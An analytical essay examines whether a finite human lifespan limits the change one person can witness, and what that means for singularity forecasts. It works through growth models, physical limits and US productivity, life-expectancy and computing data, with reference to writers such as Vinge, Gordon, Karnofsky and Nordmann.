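# Whether a finite lifespan limits the change a person can witness, and what follows for singularity forecasts

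## The argument and its premises

People see only the changes that happen between their birth and their death. Some writers conclude that one generation can witness only a limited amount of change, and some of them use this to argue against forecasts of a *technological singularity*, a hypothesised point after which technology changes too fast or too deeply for people to predict or follow. The argument depends on a substantive premise, although it is short and sounds almost trivial.

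The American aviator Charles Lindbergh was born in 1902, almost two years before the Wright brothers' first powered flight, and died in 1974, five years after the first Moon landing. The journalist Wade Roush tells the story in a 2019 *Scientific American* column, "Despite What You Might Think, Major Technological Changes Are Coming More Slowly." In June 1927, a month after flying the Atlantic alone, Lindbergh had dinner at Orville Wright's house. In July 1969, Neil Armstrong invited him to the launch of Apollo 11 as his personal guest. Could a person witness much more change than that in one lifetime, and is there a limit to how much anyone could witness?

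The argument that there is a most goes like this:

1. A person witnesses only the change that falls within their *lifetime window*, the years between birth and death.
2. That window is finite. It is about 80 years for many people now, and it was 122 for Jeanne Calment, the Frenchwoman who holds the verified record.
3. The *rate of change*, meaning the amount of change per calendar year on some stated measure, has a ceiling.
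4. So the change that any person can witness has a ceiling too.

Let X(t) be the level that some measure has reached in year t. A person born in year b who lives L years witnesses a change of W = X(b + L) − X(b), which is the sum of the yearly changes over that person's life. The premise about the rate, the *rate ceiling*, is that no year's change is ever larger than R. The conclusion, the *lifetime bound*, is that W can't be larger than R × L. The bound is 80R for an 80-year life and 122R for Calment's 122 years, about 50% more.

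The first premise is close to true by definition, as long as "witness" covers everything that happens during a person's life, whether or not the person notices it. It does show that when a person lives matters as well as how long. The mathematician John von Neumann was born eleven days after the Wrights' first flight and died in February 1957, eight months before the first satellite. He missed the whole space race, which fell within the lifetime of his near-contemporary Lindbergh.

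The first two premises don't yield the conclusion by themselves. Suppose that, on some measure, each generation sees twice as much change as the one before, so the totals are 10 units, then 20, then 40, and so on without end. Everyone still dies having seen a finite amount of change, but there is no maximum, because some later generation will exceed any given figure. The fact that every life contains a finite amount of change therefore doesn't imply that there is a finite amount no life exceeds. Only the rate ceiling justifies that step.

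The argument would also work with a slightly weaker premise, a ceiling on the average rate of change over any 80-year period, which would allow an occasional decade of very rapid change. But this ceiling is just the conclusion's limit on total change divided by 80, so someone who doubts the conclusion has no reason to accept it. A defender therefore needs an independent reason for the ceiling.

### Level and rate

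The level of technology is how advanced it is, and the rate is how much it advances in a year. Writers on a technological slowdown mostly mean the rate. Roush reports the economist Robert Gordon's view that all the key technologies of modern life, including electricity, air travel and telecommunications, were in place by 1970, and that growth could not continue at the pace of the previous hundred years. As of 2019, computing was the one notable exception. The geographer Danny Dorling makes a similar comparison in WGBH's *The Slow Burn of a Long Term Slowdown* (2020). He thinks our parents and grandparents saw much bigger changes within their lifetimes than we have, such as the tractor replacing the horse.

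All of this is compatible with a level that is still rising. A child born in 2000 may well live in a more advanced world than Lindbergh ever did and still witness less change than he did. Gordon and Dorling also don't establish an upper limit on the rate of change. If they are right, they have found the highest rate so far, which may yet be exceeded.

Physical limits seem a more promising source for a ceiling, but the obvious ones apply to the level. Holden Karnofsky points out in *This Can't Go On* that the world economy's growth of a few percent a year is very unusual by historical standards, and that it can't continue for much longer because there aren't enough atoms. A maximum level does cap the change a person can witness, but this cap doesn't depend on lifespan, since someone who lived ten thousand years would face it too. It is also extremely high. At 2% a year, an economy needs roughly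 8,100 years to grow by a factor of 10^70, which is more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the galaxy. The cap therefore rules out very little that might happen in the next 80 years.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People tend to confuse the lifetime bound with two other claims about short lives. One is that some changes are too slow for a person to see in one lifetime. The other is that human lifespans slow change itself.

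An essay headed "The Future Is Not Accelerating" makes the full case for slowness to a popular audience. It circulates unsigned as the University of Iowa Libraries' *The Slow Future!*, but the author is very probably the science journalist Annalee Newitz. Newitz's io9 essay, *The Case for Geological Optimism*, defends the same thesis and links to an earlier piece with the same title as the unsigned essay. The abstract of Newitz's talk, IEET's *Slow Futures* (2013), also describes changes that seem rapid as parts of a long process that people may not perceive within a lifetime.

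According to the essay, futurists wrongly expect every part of life to change as fast as microchips do under Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every 18 months. Most things change more slowly. Climate and evolution change over geological time. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and *Homo sapiens* is only about 200,000 years old. People reached Australia in reed boats about 50,000 years ago and the Americas about 15,000 years ago, yet ocean exploration began to transform whole civilisations only about 500 years ago. The essay suggests that today's space probes may be like those reed boats, with the climax of space exploration still thousands of years away.

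The paper then puts the human lifespan at 75 to 85 years under ideal circumstances, which is about the age of computing. On this account, computing's development looks so rapid partly "because we actually witnessed it in real time", whereas nobody watched seafaring or the climate develop from beginning to end. We "are trapped in accelerated time" and won't live to see the slow future.

This seems right as a point about perception. In a short life, people see fast changes but miss slow ones, so anyone who generalises from what they have seen will overestimate how quickly things change in general. But this doesn't support the lifetime bound, which is a limit on fast change, because the existence of slow change doesn't tell us how fast the fastest change could be. The point about computing is also weaker than it seems. People who weren't there can still count the transistors on old and new chips,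 so the speed isn't just an effect of having watched.

The essay's headline doesn't follow from its evidence either. A carbon cycle that takes millions of years doesn't stop anything else from speeding up. The boats are even evidence against the headline, because on the essay's own dates the great transformation came in the last 1% of a 50,000-year history, which is roughly what acceleration looks like. Newitz's other essay has a similar problem. It lists the asteroid impact that wiped out most of the dinosaurs among events that changed the Earth "in just a few thousand years", but an animal alive at the time would have witnessed a great deal of change that same day.

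The slow-future essay is about how much change people can see, whereas the claim that lifespans slow change itself is about causes. If views in universities, courts and electorates change mainly through *cohort turnover*, the replacement of older people by younger ones through death and birth, then human lifespans would help set the pace of history. This would provide the reason that the rate ceiling otherwise lacks.

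But defending the lifetime bound by appeal to cohort turnover would make the length of life irrelevant to how much change a person can witness. Suppose a society can change by at most K units each time its population turns over, and a turnover takes about one lifetime of L years. The maximum rate of change is then K/L per year, and the most a person can witness is K/L × L = K. People who lived to 160 would see no more change than people who lived to 80, and it would happen at half the speed. This defense is therefore inconsistent with the claim that lives are too short to contain much change.

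### Which singularity the bound would contradict

Whether any of this bears on the singularity depends on what a writer means by the word. The idea goes back at least to Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), which recalls a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology. That progress seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Later writers usually credit the remark to von Neumann himself, but Ulam reports only what the conversation was about.

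Vernor Vinge (1993) gave the word "singularity" its lasting meaning in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence. At that point, he wrote, "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought von Neumann had meant only ordinary progress, and that without superhuman minds such progress would bring a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb.

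Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, but humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected rapid change because he thought machines that ran such experiments faster still would outpace humans by as much as humans outpace natural selection. If he is right, a rate ceiling set by the speed of human thought holds only while humans do the thinking. He expected this change within the lifetimes of many of his readers, and admitted that he would sometimes have felt more comfortable if it were a thousand years away rather than twenty.

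Vinge also quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that an *intelligence explosion* would follow. More recently, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI systems improve AI software, chip technology and chip production respectively. The software loop has the shortest delays and the production loop the longest, because it requires building factories. How fast an explosion could go therefore depends partly on which loops it needs.

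In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, sorted these ideas into schools. He distinguished Vinge's unpredictability, Good's explosion and a general belief in accelerating change. He thought the moderate versions support one another but the strong versions conflict. For example, a forecaster who extends Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is predicting what Vinge called unpredictable. In Yudkowsky's summary, the accelerating-change school holds that people expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes, and so expect too little. The slow-future essay also treats a lifetime as a poor guide to future change, but holds that it leads people to expect too much.

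In the literal mathematical sense, which *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) also discusses, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually by going to infinity. The function here is the rate of progress. The paper applies this sense to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects a singularity by 2045 based on an exponential trend. His forecast fits the definition poorly, because exponential growth, a constant percentage per year, has a finite value on every date, and the billionfold multiplication of intelligence he predicts is finite too. Growth must be faster than exponential to reach infinity on a particular date. For example, a quantity equal to 1 divided by the number of years left before some date is 0.1 ten years out, 1 one year out and 365 one day out, and it has no value on the date itself. Such curves can follow from fairly modest assumptions. Anders Sandberg (2009), in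 *An overview of models of technological singularity*, concludes that even small increasing returns, where doubling the inputs more than doubles the output, tend to produce radical growth.

The lifetime bound directly contradicts only the claim that the rate of change becomes literally infinite. Even there, the length of life doesn't matter, because a rate that never exceeds R never goes to infinity, however long anyone lives. Whether the bound conflicts with an intelligence explosion depends on the value of R. In Yudkowsky's version, the explosion ends at physical limits, so it is compatible with a ceiling on the rate, provided the ceiling is high. To turn the bound into an objection, a critic would have to specify R and show that an explosion needs more than 80R.

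The bound limits how much happens in a lifetime, but it doesn't limit unpredictability. A fairly small change can make the future unpredictable if it falls in the right place. Yudkowsky's example is the chess computer Deep Blue. To know where it would move, a person would have to play at its level, whether or not anything else in the world was changing quickly.

Some authors use "singularity" more loosely. Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, describe it as an event or phase that will radically change human civilisation. By that standard, industrialisation would seem to count. Newitz, a critic of the idea, comes close to conceding this in io9's *Why the Singularity isn't going to happen*, which calls penicillin and the machinery of mass production "Singularity-level" technologies and objects mainly that they created new problems as they solved old ones. A bound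 on the change a person can witness can't exclude a singularity of that size if it allows for what past generations saw.

Under one old definition, the singularity would even support the bound. Yudkowsky mentions that a group of futurists called the Extropians once defined the singularity as the time when technology develops at its fastest, just before it starts to slow down. He found this definition uninteresting because nothing follows from it. But it assumes that the rate of change has a peak, and the people who lived through that peak would probably have witnessed the most change. The physicist Theodore Modis claims that these people are the baby boomers.

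## How much change fits into a lifetime under different patterns of growth

A generation that sees more change than any before or after it, as Modis claims of the baby boomers, can exist only if the rate of change rises and then falls. Other patterns are possible, and they give different answers to whether a finite life limits what a person can witness. To compare them, let r(t) be the rate of change in year t. A person born in year b who lives L years witnesses

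W(b) = ∫ r(t) dt, with t running from b to b + L.

The change a person witnesses in a lifetime is the level at death minus the level at birth. On a graph of the rate of change against time, it is the area under the curve between those two dates. Every 80-year life covers the same width of the graph, so one generation sees more change than another only if the curve is higher, on average, during its lifetime.

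### Constant and exponential growth

If change occurs at a constant rate of c units per year, everyone who lives 80 years witnesses 80c units, whether they were born in 1200 or 2000. Someone who lives 160 years witnesses twice as much. The lifetime bound holds exactly in this case because the rate ceiling R equals c.

Under exponential growth at 2% a year, the level multiplies by 1.02^80, or about 4.9, over an 80-year life. Everyone who lives that long sees the same proportional change, but people born later see a larger absolute change. Someone born when the level is 100 sees it reach 488, a change of 388. Someone born on the day that person dies sees it go from 488 to 2,377, a change of 1,889. The absolute change per lifetime has no maximum as long as the growth continues.

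If output has long grown exponentially and doubles in less than 80 years, an 80-year-old at any date can truthfully say that the world has produced more during their life than in all earlier history. The same observation today would not by itself show that the present is unusual. Suppose the world's yearly output of something has grown by 2% a year for a very long time. The total ever produced also grows by 2% a year, so 80 years ago it was about 20% of what it is now, and the other 80% dates from the latest lifetime. At 3% a year, that share is 91%. It is more than half as long as growth exceeds about 0.9% a year, the rate at which output doubles in 80 years.

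Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, made this kind of calculation famous in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Derek J. de Solla Price Quotes*, he estimates that 80 to 90 percent of all the scientists who had ever lived were alive when he wrote. He adds that a young scientist starting out would find, at the end of his career, that 80 to 90 percent of all scientific work had taken place "before his very eyes".

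If the number of scientists who have ever lived doubles every 15 years, it doubles three times during a 45-year career, growing eightfold. Seven-eighths of all scientists therefore joined during that career, and most of them are presumably still alive. Price's estimates of the doubling time for science as a whole ran from 10 to 15 years, and 10 years would raise the share to 96%. A reviewer for The New York Review of Books gives a doubling time of 20 years for really good work alone, which would lower the share to 79%.

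Recent estimates still put the share of all scientists who ever lived that are alive today at 80 to 90%. Gastfriend looked at PhDs, patents and papers in *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today*, and found that the number of new PhDs had doubled about every 18 years since 1961. If scientists get their doctorates at 27 and die at 80, 90% of all scientists up to 2012 were still alive that year. This is a rough estimate, since it leaves out everyone before 1900 and relies on backward extrapolation for most countries it covers. Wang and Barabási (2021), in *Big Science*, also give 80 to 90%, with the scientific literature doubling every 12 years.

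Gastfriend takes the statistic as a sign that a blistering pace of innovation is on its way. It can't show that by itself.

As the New York reviewer saw, if the doubling time is constant, most science has always been recent. A scientist in 1700 could have said the same thing. The share of science that is recent depends on how the doubling time compares with the length of a career, so a constant doubling time doesn't set any generation apart.

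### Growth that levels off

Price didn't think the doubling could last. Another hundredfold increase would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population", and he put this "scientific doomsday" less than a century away. (At one doubling every 15 years, a hundredfold increase takes almost exactly 100 years.) He concluded that the exponential curve was the early part of a logistic one, an S-shaped curve that is steepest at its midpoint and then flattens towards a ceiling.

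The formula for such a curve is X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − m))), where M is the ceiling, m is the year of the midpoint and α is roughly the yearly growth rate in the early stages. The rate of change peaks in year m, at αM/4. A person therefore witnesses the most change if their life is centred on year m. The share of M they witness is tanh(αL/4), where L is their lifespan in years and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1. With α = 0.05 and an 80-year life, αL/4 is exactly 1 and the share is 76%. People who live in the 80 years before or after that life each see about 12%.

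A life centred 20 years before or after the midpoint still takes in 68% of the total change. Modis's case for the baby boomers relies on fitting a curve of this kind to history, so an error of a decade or two in the midpoint would matter less than an error in the choice of curve.

The lifetime bound holds under logistic growth, but it is often not very informative. With α = 0.05, the peak rate multiplied by 80 years equals M, but the best-placed person sees only 76% of M. With α = 0.1, the bound is 2M, twice as much change as will ever occur, and the best-placed person sees 96% of M. When the whole transition fits comfortably inside a lifetime, extra years add very little. Lifespan matters much only when the curve is slow. With α = 0.01, the best-placed person sees just under 20% of M, almost exactly what the bound allows, and someone who lived twice as long would see nearly twice as much.

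Here too, measuring change as a ratio alters which lifetime sees the most. On the α = 0.05 curve, the level rises 48-fold in the 80 years before the central life, 7.4-fold during it and only 13% in the 80 years after it. By this measure, people who lived early, when the level was still very low, saw the most change.

It is hard to tell exponential from logistic growth while living through it. Forty years before its midpoint, the α = 0.05 logistic curve is only 12% below a pure exponential with the same early growth, and at the midpoint it is half as high. Writers since Price have disagreed, for example, about whether the exponential growth of science has ended. *The Big Crunch* (Goodstein 1994) argues that it ended around 1969. Gastfriend replies that the evidence for this came mainly from the United States, where the growth in PhDs did level off after 1971, while China's growth kept the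 world total rising.

Both could be right, because a total can keep growing exponentially while each of its parts follows an S-curve, provided new curves start as old ones flatten. Vinge (2005) describes computer hardware this way, with overall improvement following the tops of the individual technologies' curves. So a slowdown in one country or technology isn't enough to show that the total has passed its midpoint. But new curves may stop appearing even if the total is still rising.

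### Growth that keeps speeding up

Under hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. An example is r(t) = K/(T − t), where T is that date and K is a constant that sets the scale. A person who dies before T witnesses K × ln((T − b)/(T − b − L)), where ln is the natural logarithm. The table uses T = 2045 only as an illustration. Its last column gives the factor by which the level rises during each life, using the same formula with K = 1 for growth counted in ratios.

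| Born | Dies at 80 | Years left until 2045 | Witnessed change | Rise in the level if K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1980 | 65 | 0.80K | 2.2-fold |
| 1950 | 2030 | 15 | 1.85K | 6.3-fold |
| 1964 | 2044 | 1 | 4.39K | 81-fold |
| 1965 | 2045 | 0 | no limit | no limit |

All four people live equally long, but the person born in 1964 sees more than five times as much change as the person born in 1900, with more than 60% of it coming in their last 14 years. For the person born in 1965, the total has no limit, though it gets large surprisingly slowly. If that person died one day before the critical date, the total would be only about 10K.

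*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) defines a singularity as "infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time", which in the terms used here means an infinite W for a finite L. It illustrates this with an argument from Yudkowsky. Suppose researchers need two years to double the speed of computers, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The systems then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, so in theory someone would have to live only four more years to witness infinitely many doublings.

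The economic version doesn't depend on AI. In an essay for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, David Roodman suggests that a larger world economy has more capacity to innovate and may therefore double faster the next time. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) uses many thousands of years of data on gross world product, the total output of the world economy, to fit a model that includes random shocks. In the fitted model, output is almost certain to explode to infinity, and the median year for this is 2047. Roodman (2026) reports the same median and argues that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, reach a similar date, 2052 give or take ten years, from both population and economic data.

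The long record shows economic growth accelerating, which a single exponential can't produce. Hutter cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the economy doubled every 250,000 years among foragers, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era. Over an 80-year life, those doubling times imply growth of about 0.02%, 6% and 3,900%.

Hanson's numbers would also fit a few separate exponential eras, which, unlike a hyperbola, give no date for reaching infinity. Karnofsky acknowledges an open debate about whether Roodman fitted the right kind of curve. In his abstract, Roodman contrasts the model with the stable growth of recent decades and calls the near-certain explosion it predicts implausible, though he doesn't think this is enough to discard the approach. Population also shows the risk of extrapolating from a hyperbola. It followed one until about 1958, according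 to *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024), and a 1960 forecast extended that curve to an infinite population in 2026.

But doubt about a particular forecast doesn't establish the maximum rate of change that the lifetime bound requires. Without that maximum, exponential growth means the absolute change seen in a lifetime can keep increasing across generations without limit, and hyperbolic growth means there is no limit even within one life.

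### Whether physical limits supply the ceiling

One reply is that nothing in the physical world becomes infinite, so there must be a ceiling. The premise is very plausible. Johansen and Sornette expect the finite size of the world to smooth out the approach to their critical date. Roodman finds that the infinities disappear once the model includes natural resources, although an explosion can then lead to an implosion.

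Getting rid of the infinity doesn't produce a useful ceiling, though. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* points out that its growth equation reaches infinity at a finite date when time runs continuously, but not when time moves in steps. A simple rule of this type is to add the square of the current level at each step. Starting from 1, the level goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. Every number in the series is finite and there is still no largest one. (In continuous time the same rule reaches infinity within the length of the first step.)

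W measures net change, so someone born before a boom who dies after the crash could have a W close to zero despite having lived through more upheaval than anyone before them. Counting falls as well as rises requires adding up the size of each year's change, regardless of direction. The lifetime bound then also needs a limit on the speed of collapse.

Karnofsky uses the number of atoms in the galaxy to estimate how high the physical ceiling might be. After 8,200 years of growth at 2% a year, each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Nobody could bring in matter from outside the galaxy in that time, because even light couldn't travel far enough.

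Those 8,200 years are about a hundred lifetimes, and the economy would grow 4.9-fold in each of them. Karnofsky cites a similar calculation for energy that reaches a limit sooner. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would match the combined output of all the stars in the galaxy within 2,500 years, or about 31 lifetimes.

Some readers objected that value can grow without using more matter, since people can keep inventing better experiences. Karnofsky answers with an extreme case in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. Suppose the best second of someone's life were worth as much as the whole world's yearly output, and every atom in the galaxy were a person enjoying a year of such seconds. Karnofsky calculates that an economy growing at 2% a year would reach that level in 9,150 years. (The essay uses 3 × 10^8 seconds in a year, which is ten times too many, but correcting this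 brings the date forward by only a little over a century.) For growth to continue for another 1,200 years, each of those people's years would have to become about 20 billion times better still.

As Karnofsky acknowledges, this doesn't prove that such growth is impossible, but it does make the objection look very strained. The dispute hardly matters for the lifetime bound. If Karnofsky is right, growth at the present pace would reach its ceiling in about a hundred lifetimes, and if the objectors are right, there may be no ceiling.

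Other readers dismissed the limit because something thousands of years off seems irrelevant now. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky responds by imagining an observer billions of years old, who would see present growth as having only just begun. This is a fair answer to the question of whether our era is unusual. But the lifetime bound applies to observers who live 80 years, and for them it seems right to dismiss such a distant limit.

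A limit on size also doesn't stop the economy from reaching that size quickly. By Karnofsky's figures, an economy that doubled every year would hit the limits within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would hit them within 20 years, or a quarter of one lifetime. Hutter similarly argues that the laws of physics probably rule out a strictly infinite singularity, but that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would reasonably approximate one.

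The 20-year figure needs correcting, because nobody could gather the atoms of a whole galaxy in 20 years. The speed of light limits how much growth a person can witness, and the limit rises with lifespan because a civilisation can reach more atoms in a longer time. In 80 years, an expanding civilisation could reach at most the few thousand stars within 80 light-years, which contain very roughly 10^60 atoms. If the economy could grow to at most one copy of today's economy per atom, it could become 10^60 times larger within a lifetime. At 2% a year, that much growth would take about 7,000 years.

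## What counts as change, and how the measure decides the answer

An American who lived from 1885 to 1965 was born when most homes used oil lamps and died in a time of jet travel and nuclear weapons. An American who lived from 1945 to 2025 was born into a country that already had cars, radio and the atomic bomb, and died in one with smartphones and AI systems that hold conversations. Which of them witnessed more change depends on the measure chosen as X in the formula W = X(b + L) − X(b).

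Both Americans lived through 1945–1965, so the comparison is between 1885–1945, which only the earlier one saw, and 1965–2025, which only the later one saw. The table gives rounded figures for the United States, with output and income as multiples of their 1885 levels.

| Measure | 1885 to 1965 | 1945 to 2025 | Larger ratio | Larger absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 1 to 5.9 | 3.4 to 16 | Earlier life | Later life |
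| Income per head | 1 to 4.9 | 3.3 to 13–16 | Earlier life, or a tie | Later life |
| Life expectancy at birth, years | 45 to 70 | 66 to 79 | Earlier life | Earlier life |
| Speed of ordinary long-distance travel, mph | 60 to 570 | 300 to 570 | Earlier life | Earlier life |
| Highest speed anyone had reached, mph | 80 to 17,500 | 600 to 24,800 | Earlier life | Later life |
| Computing per dollar | Slow gains until the 1940s | More than a billionfold | Later life | Later life |

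### Output and income

Robert Gordon, the economist who thinks the key technologies of modern life were in place by 1970, relies mainly on output per hour of work. *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (Gordon, 2016), a summary of his book, gives US growth rates of 1.50% a year for 1890–1920, 2.82% for 1920–1970 and 1.62% for 1970–2014. The table extends the first rate back to 1885. For the years since 2014 it uses 1.4%, the recent ten-year average in The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. On these figures, output per hour rose 5.9-fold during the earlier life and 4.7-fold during the later one. But the later American started from a level more than three times as high, so the absolute gain in that lifetime was about 2.6 times as large.

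People can easily choose between ratios and absolute amounts without noticing. In a guest post on a Caixin blog, Gordon says that output per hour grew by 2.33% a year from 1891 to 1972 and by 1.55% a year from 1972 to 2012, and that the years before 1972 therefore contributed three-quarters of the cumulative gain. That is right if every percentage point of growth counts equally. But an hour of work produced about 6.5 times as much in 1972 as in 1891, and about 12 times as much in 2012, so the 40 years after 1972 contributed half of the absolute gain in a third of the time.

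Percentage growth probably reflects how much growth matters to people better than absolute growth does, since an extra $1,000 a year makes more difference to a poor household than to a rich one. But the choice between the two measures affects the lifetime bound. US productivity had its fastest half-century of percentage growth in the past, so someone could argue that the rate has peaked, though the same data show no peak in absolute growth.

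The gap between the two lives is smaller when measured by income per head. Gordon (2014), in *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, puts average growth in real GDP per head at 2.0% a year from 1891 to 2007. At that rate, income rises 4.9-fold over any 80-year life. Growth was slower in the later American's last 18 years. If it fell to the 0.9% a year that Gordon forecast, the rise during that life was 4.0-fold, and the actual figure is probably between the two. Wartime production also peaked in 1945, so starting from that year lowers the measured rise. One reason for the smaller gap is that Americans used some of their earlier productivity gains to work less. According to Gordon (2018), hours of work per person fell by 0.36% a year from 1920 to 1970, then stayed flat until 2006.

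### Living conditions

Gordon's case for the earlier period is also about daily life. He calls 1870–1970 a revolution unique in human history, which freed American households from hard manual labour, household drudgery, darkness, isolation and early death. He credits a cluster of "Great Inventions" in the late nineteenth century, above all electricity and the internal combustion engine. The contributions of education and extra capital per worker to productivity growth were similar across his three periods. Economists call the remainder total factor productivity and treat it as a rough measure of innovation. It grew almost three times as fast in 1920–1970 as before or after.

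Gordon (2016), in *Off Its Pinnacle*, argues that progress since 1970 has been dazzling but narrow, and mostly confined to entertainment, communication and information. He goes through the economy sector by sector. In offices, for example, networked computers and flat screens had replaced typewriters and filing cabinets by 2005, but "then progress stopped." He says much the same of shops, with their bar-code scanners, and of banks, whose cash machines date from the last century.

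Life expectancy supports him on both ways of counting. He puts life expectancy at birth at 45 years in 1870, which had probably not risen much by 1885, and at 72 in 1970. The earlier American saw a gain of about 25 years and the later one about 13. But some of these improvements can happen only once. Infant mortality fell from 22% in 1890 to less than 1% at some point after 1950, and no later generation of Americans can witness another fall of 21 percentage points. When a measure has a natural limit like this, the generation that saw the most change will be in the past, whatever happens to technology.

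Travel speed shows how much the answer can depend on the exact measure. An express train in 1885 went about 60 miles an hour, and a jet in 1965 flew at nearly ten times that speed. The later American was born when the best propeller airliners flew at about 300 miles an hour and died when jets were no faster than in 1965. In between, Concorde carried passengers across the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound, but it stopped flying in 2003, so a comparison of the first and last years of that life leaves it out. If the measure is the highest speed any human had reached, the later American sees the larger absolute gain, because the Apollo 10 astronauts set the record in 1969.

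The result also depends on the country. According to a review of Gordon's book in Books & Ideas, Western Europe and Japan went through this modernisation mainly between 1950 and 1975, by adopting technologies the United States already had. Someone born in Japan in 1945 may therefore have seen much of the change that an American born in 1885 saw.

### Nordmann's grandmother

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann uses the same kind of argument, drawn from his own family, against forecasts of a singularity. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he says that these forecasts start by assuming technology has accelerated, whereas he has seen less progress than his parents did, "let alone my grandparents". His grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, plastics, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Child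 mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% during her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, credits his own lifetime mainly with the information age and the birth-control pill, and says that biotechnology and nanotechnology haven't affected his life at all.

Nordmann's comparison is somewhat unfair. He was about 52 when he wrote, so he was comparing two-thirds of a life with a whole one. He also counts the telephone and the computer among the changes his grandmother saw, although Bell patented the telephone in 1876, before she was born, and very few people had used a computer by the 1960s. So he includes inventions that either first appeared or became common during her life, but he leaves biotechnology off his own list because it hadn't yet changed his life. If inventions count from when people started using them, the computer should be on his list.

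A reader commenting as TomC began by agreeing with Nordmann, tried to list what had changed since about 1957, and changed his mind after about a hundred items. But the length of a list depends on how finely its author divides things. TomC counts personal, portable and handheld computers as three items, whereas Nordmann has one entry for the computer. Attempts to count milestones, events that an author treats as major turning points in history, face the same difficulty.

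Nordmann also rejects the usual evidence for acceleration, a chart of productivity that is almost flat until about 1750 and then rises steeply. He attributes the rise to capitalism, since new markets and a finer division of labour can increase output without any new technology. This is a reasonable objection to using output to measure technology, but it doesn't show that the person who lived earlier saw more change. It also weakens the support that Gordon's growth rates give Nordmann's conclusion.

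### What the output figures miss

Output statistics handle new goods badly. To measure real growth, statisticians divide spending by a price index, and if the index isn't adjusted for improvements in a product, the growth figures leave them out. A free map on a phone may even reduce measured output, because people stop buying paper ones. Someone who thinks the later American saw more can therefore argue that Gordon's growth rates omit much of what people have gained from digital technology.

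Gordon agrees that the statistics miss a lot but thinks they missed more before 1970. They left out most of the value of clean running water, waste disposal, indoor bathrooms and infant survival. The US consumer price index didn't include cars until 1936, but after the war statisticians carefully tracked improvements in them, and they later developed special methods for computers. He cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who put a value on falling mortality and found that including it tripled the growth rate of income per head in both 1900–1929 and 1929–1950. To argue from these unmeasured gains that the later American saw more change, someone would have to show that search engines and free video calls are worth more than sewers and the survival of one baby in five.

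Defenders of the digital age can also say that its effects were still spreading. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that productivity follows a "J-curve" after a major new technology. Measured productivity first falls while firms retrain people and reorganise work, and the gains appear later. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) reports that he and Gordon have a $400 bet on this. According to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Brynjolfsson's benchmark is productivity growth of 1.8% a year through the 2020s, compared with an average of 1.1% in the 2010s.

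US productivity growth has picked up since Gordon and Brynjolfsson made their bet. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts it at 2.4% a year since 2022, up from 1.3% in 2013–2019. So far, that makes Gordon's forecast of 1.20% a year for 2015–2040 look too low. Estimates for 2025 alone range from 1.9%, in Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)*, to Brynjolfsson's 2.7%.

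It is less clear that AI is responsible. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that the rise mostly predates generative AI and that AI has had only a small effect on overall productivity so far. But they expect its effects to be large and lasting eventually.

This hardly changes the comparison between the two lives. Growing one percentage point faster for three years raises output at the end of an 80-year life by only about 3%, and only people still alive will see what happens after 2025. But if Brynjolfsson is right, the later American having seen less change on some measures is only weak evidence that children born now will see less too.

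### A single technology

Measured by computing, the later American saw far more change. *The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015) repeats a comparison by Kurzweil, whose phone was about a thousand times as powerful as the computer he had used at MIT 40 years earlier and cost about a millionth as much. Computing per dollar had therefore grown about a billionfold, doubling roughly every 16 months. Nothing comparable happened between 1885 and 1945, when people did most calculations by hand or on mechanical calculators.

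Even here, which person saw more absolute change depends on whether we measure the price of a calculation or the number of calculations a dollar buys. Suppose, for illustration, that a calculation cost $1 in 1885, 10 cents in 1945, a hundredth of a cent in 1965 and practically nothing in 2025. The price fell by almost a dollar during the earlier life (1885 to 1965) and by only about 10 cents during the later one (1945 to 2025). But the number of calculations a dollar could buy rose from 1 to 10,000 during the earlier life, and from 10 to many billions during the later one.

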